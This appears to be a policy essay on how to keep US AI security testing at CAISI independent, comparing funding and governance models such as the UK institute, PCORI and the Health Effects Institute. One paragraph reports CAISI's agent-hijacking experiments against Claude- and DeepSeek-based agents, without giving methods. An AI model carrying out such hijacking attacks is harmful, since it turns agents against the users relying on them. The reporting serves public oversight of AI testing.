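The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate serious cyber incidents, with members from agencies and from companies, including Microsoft. In 2023, Chinese state-backed hackers got into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud service. Egan and colleagues recount that the board's April 2024 report called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and blamed avoidable errors. The board's public criticism of one of the largest technology companies is good evidence that members from industry don't always protect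 companies in their own sector.

But the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. An official said the board was "going in the wrong direction" and would return at the right time. There is no evidence that the report on Microsoft led to the dismissals, but they show how easily a government can remove people who have the right to publish.

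CAISI's own record is mixed. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were far easier to hijack than agents built on American ones. This is weak evidence of its independence, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and the finding suited the administration. Its hijacking experiments from January 2025 are better evidence, since they showed publicly that new attacks usually succeeded against an agent using Anthropic's Claude. CAISI has since stopped publishing reports like that one. In its budget request, NIST promises four published evaluations in fiscal year 2027 with current funding and eight with the increase, so outsiders can check whether such reports resume.

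NIST also plans to follow a new rule on research grants that would bar researchers from using federal money to publish results unless a statute requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. The stated purpose is to save money, and researchers could still post papers online for free. But an official who disliked a finding could make it harder to publish in a journal that charges a fee by withholding approval.

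### What access buys

Defenders of the testing agreements argue that CAISI has found much that outsiders could not have found. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and publish the results. However, AI testers can't buy the inside access that developers have given CAISI, whereas anyone can buy a car to test.

Suppose a company gives testers access to its AI system and they find ten flaws. The company fixes all ten, but its agreement with the testers lets them publish only two. Outsiders without access find three flaws and publish all three, and the company fixes those too. The first arrangement makes the company's customers safer, but other developers learn more from the outsiders. Confidential testing is therefore worth having if it leads to repairs, though it is a poor way to tell the public whether a product is safe.

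OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. This suggests the company finds the tests useful. It may also prefer a tester that tells it about problems privately over a regulator that would publish them or impose fines.

### Britain's larger institute

According to ABC News, CAISI has about one-eighth the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. That implies the British institute has roughly $80 million a year, more than Egan and colleagues proposed for CAISI. The British institute has kept publishing, and its larger budget helps to explain how it could spend several months testing one company's safeguards.

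The UK AI Security Institute's legal position is no stronger than CAISI's. It belongs to a government department, has no statute of its own, and can't require a developer to hand over a model. Britain has published some of its agreements with developers, including a general memorandum with OpenAI from July 2025 that is explicitly not legally binding. Most of the developers whose cooperation the institute needs are American, so the British government has less influence over them than the White House does.

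Politics has affected the British institute too. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, four months before the Americans dropped "Safety" from theirs. Two institutes are still safer than one, because if the US government suppressed the results of a joint test, the British staff would know about them, though a confidentiality agreement might stop them from publishing.

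### Safeguards that work elsewhere

In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The sum is also less than the president requested for 2027. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called it "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. CAISI also appears in Obernolte and Trahan's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would override many state AI laws, so CAISI's legal status could become part of a much larger dispute.

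Being established by law does seem to help a programme keep its funding. NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers, dates from a 1988 law. The president's 2027 request would end its $175 million in federal funding, and the House version restored all of it. Unlike CAISI, the programme also has centres in every state, so many members of Congress have constituents who use it.

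Congress can protect the money by setting up a trust fund. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which compares medical treatments, gets part of its income from a fee on health insurance plans. Congress created the institute in 2010 and in 2019 extended its funding for ten years. A similar fee on large AI developers could support testing without yearly votes, and a developer could not stop paying because it disliked a result.

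An agency can also have a foundation that accepts private gifts on its behalf. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has raised money for medical research since the 1990s. In 2018, NIH cancelled a study of moderate drinking for which alcohol companies had pledged most of the money through the foundation. An internal review had found that NIH staff sought funding from the companies and that the study's design was likely to favour a finding of health benefits. An AI foundation would need to prevent donors from influencing how tests are designed.

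The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, shows how mixed funding can avoid this. Since 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency has typically paid about half of its core budget and vehicle makers the rest. Committees independent of the sponsors choose and review the studies, and the institute publishes the results whether or not the sponsors like them. If the government and six AI developers funded a $60 million testing body this way, with each developer paying $5 million, a developer that left in anger would reduce the budget by only 8 percent. But it could also withdraw its models, which no other sponsor could replace.

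A deadline for publishing flaws would protect testers' independence only if the access agreement also gave them a right to publish. The developer could correct mistakes in the report but not veto it. Congress set a similar deadline for the medical research institute, which must release findings within 90 days.

Disclosing interests is a cheaper option. Since 2014 a federal website has listed payments from drug and device companies to individual American doctors. A register for AI security could show whether the people who write guidance own shares in AI companies or recently worked for one. Readers could then consider those interests when judging the advice, although the conflicts would remain.

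Universities and civil society groups could also have seats on the body that governs testing. The medical research institute's board has seats for patients and doctors as well as insurers and drug makers. CAISI's consortium includes universities and civil society groups, but membership gives them no vote on the centre's budget or on what it publishes.

Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board that combines several of these ideas. It would have full-time members, clear criteria for appointing them, a commitment to publish as much as possible, and the power to demand information from companies. Congress would also have to protect its members by law. An executive order created the earlier cyber board, so the next administration could remove all its members without a vote.
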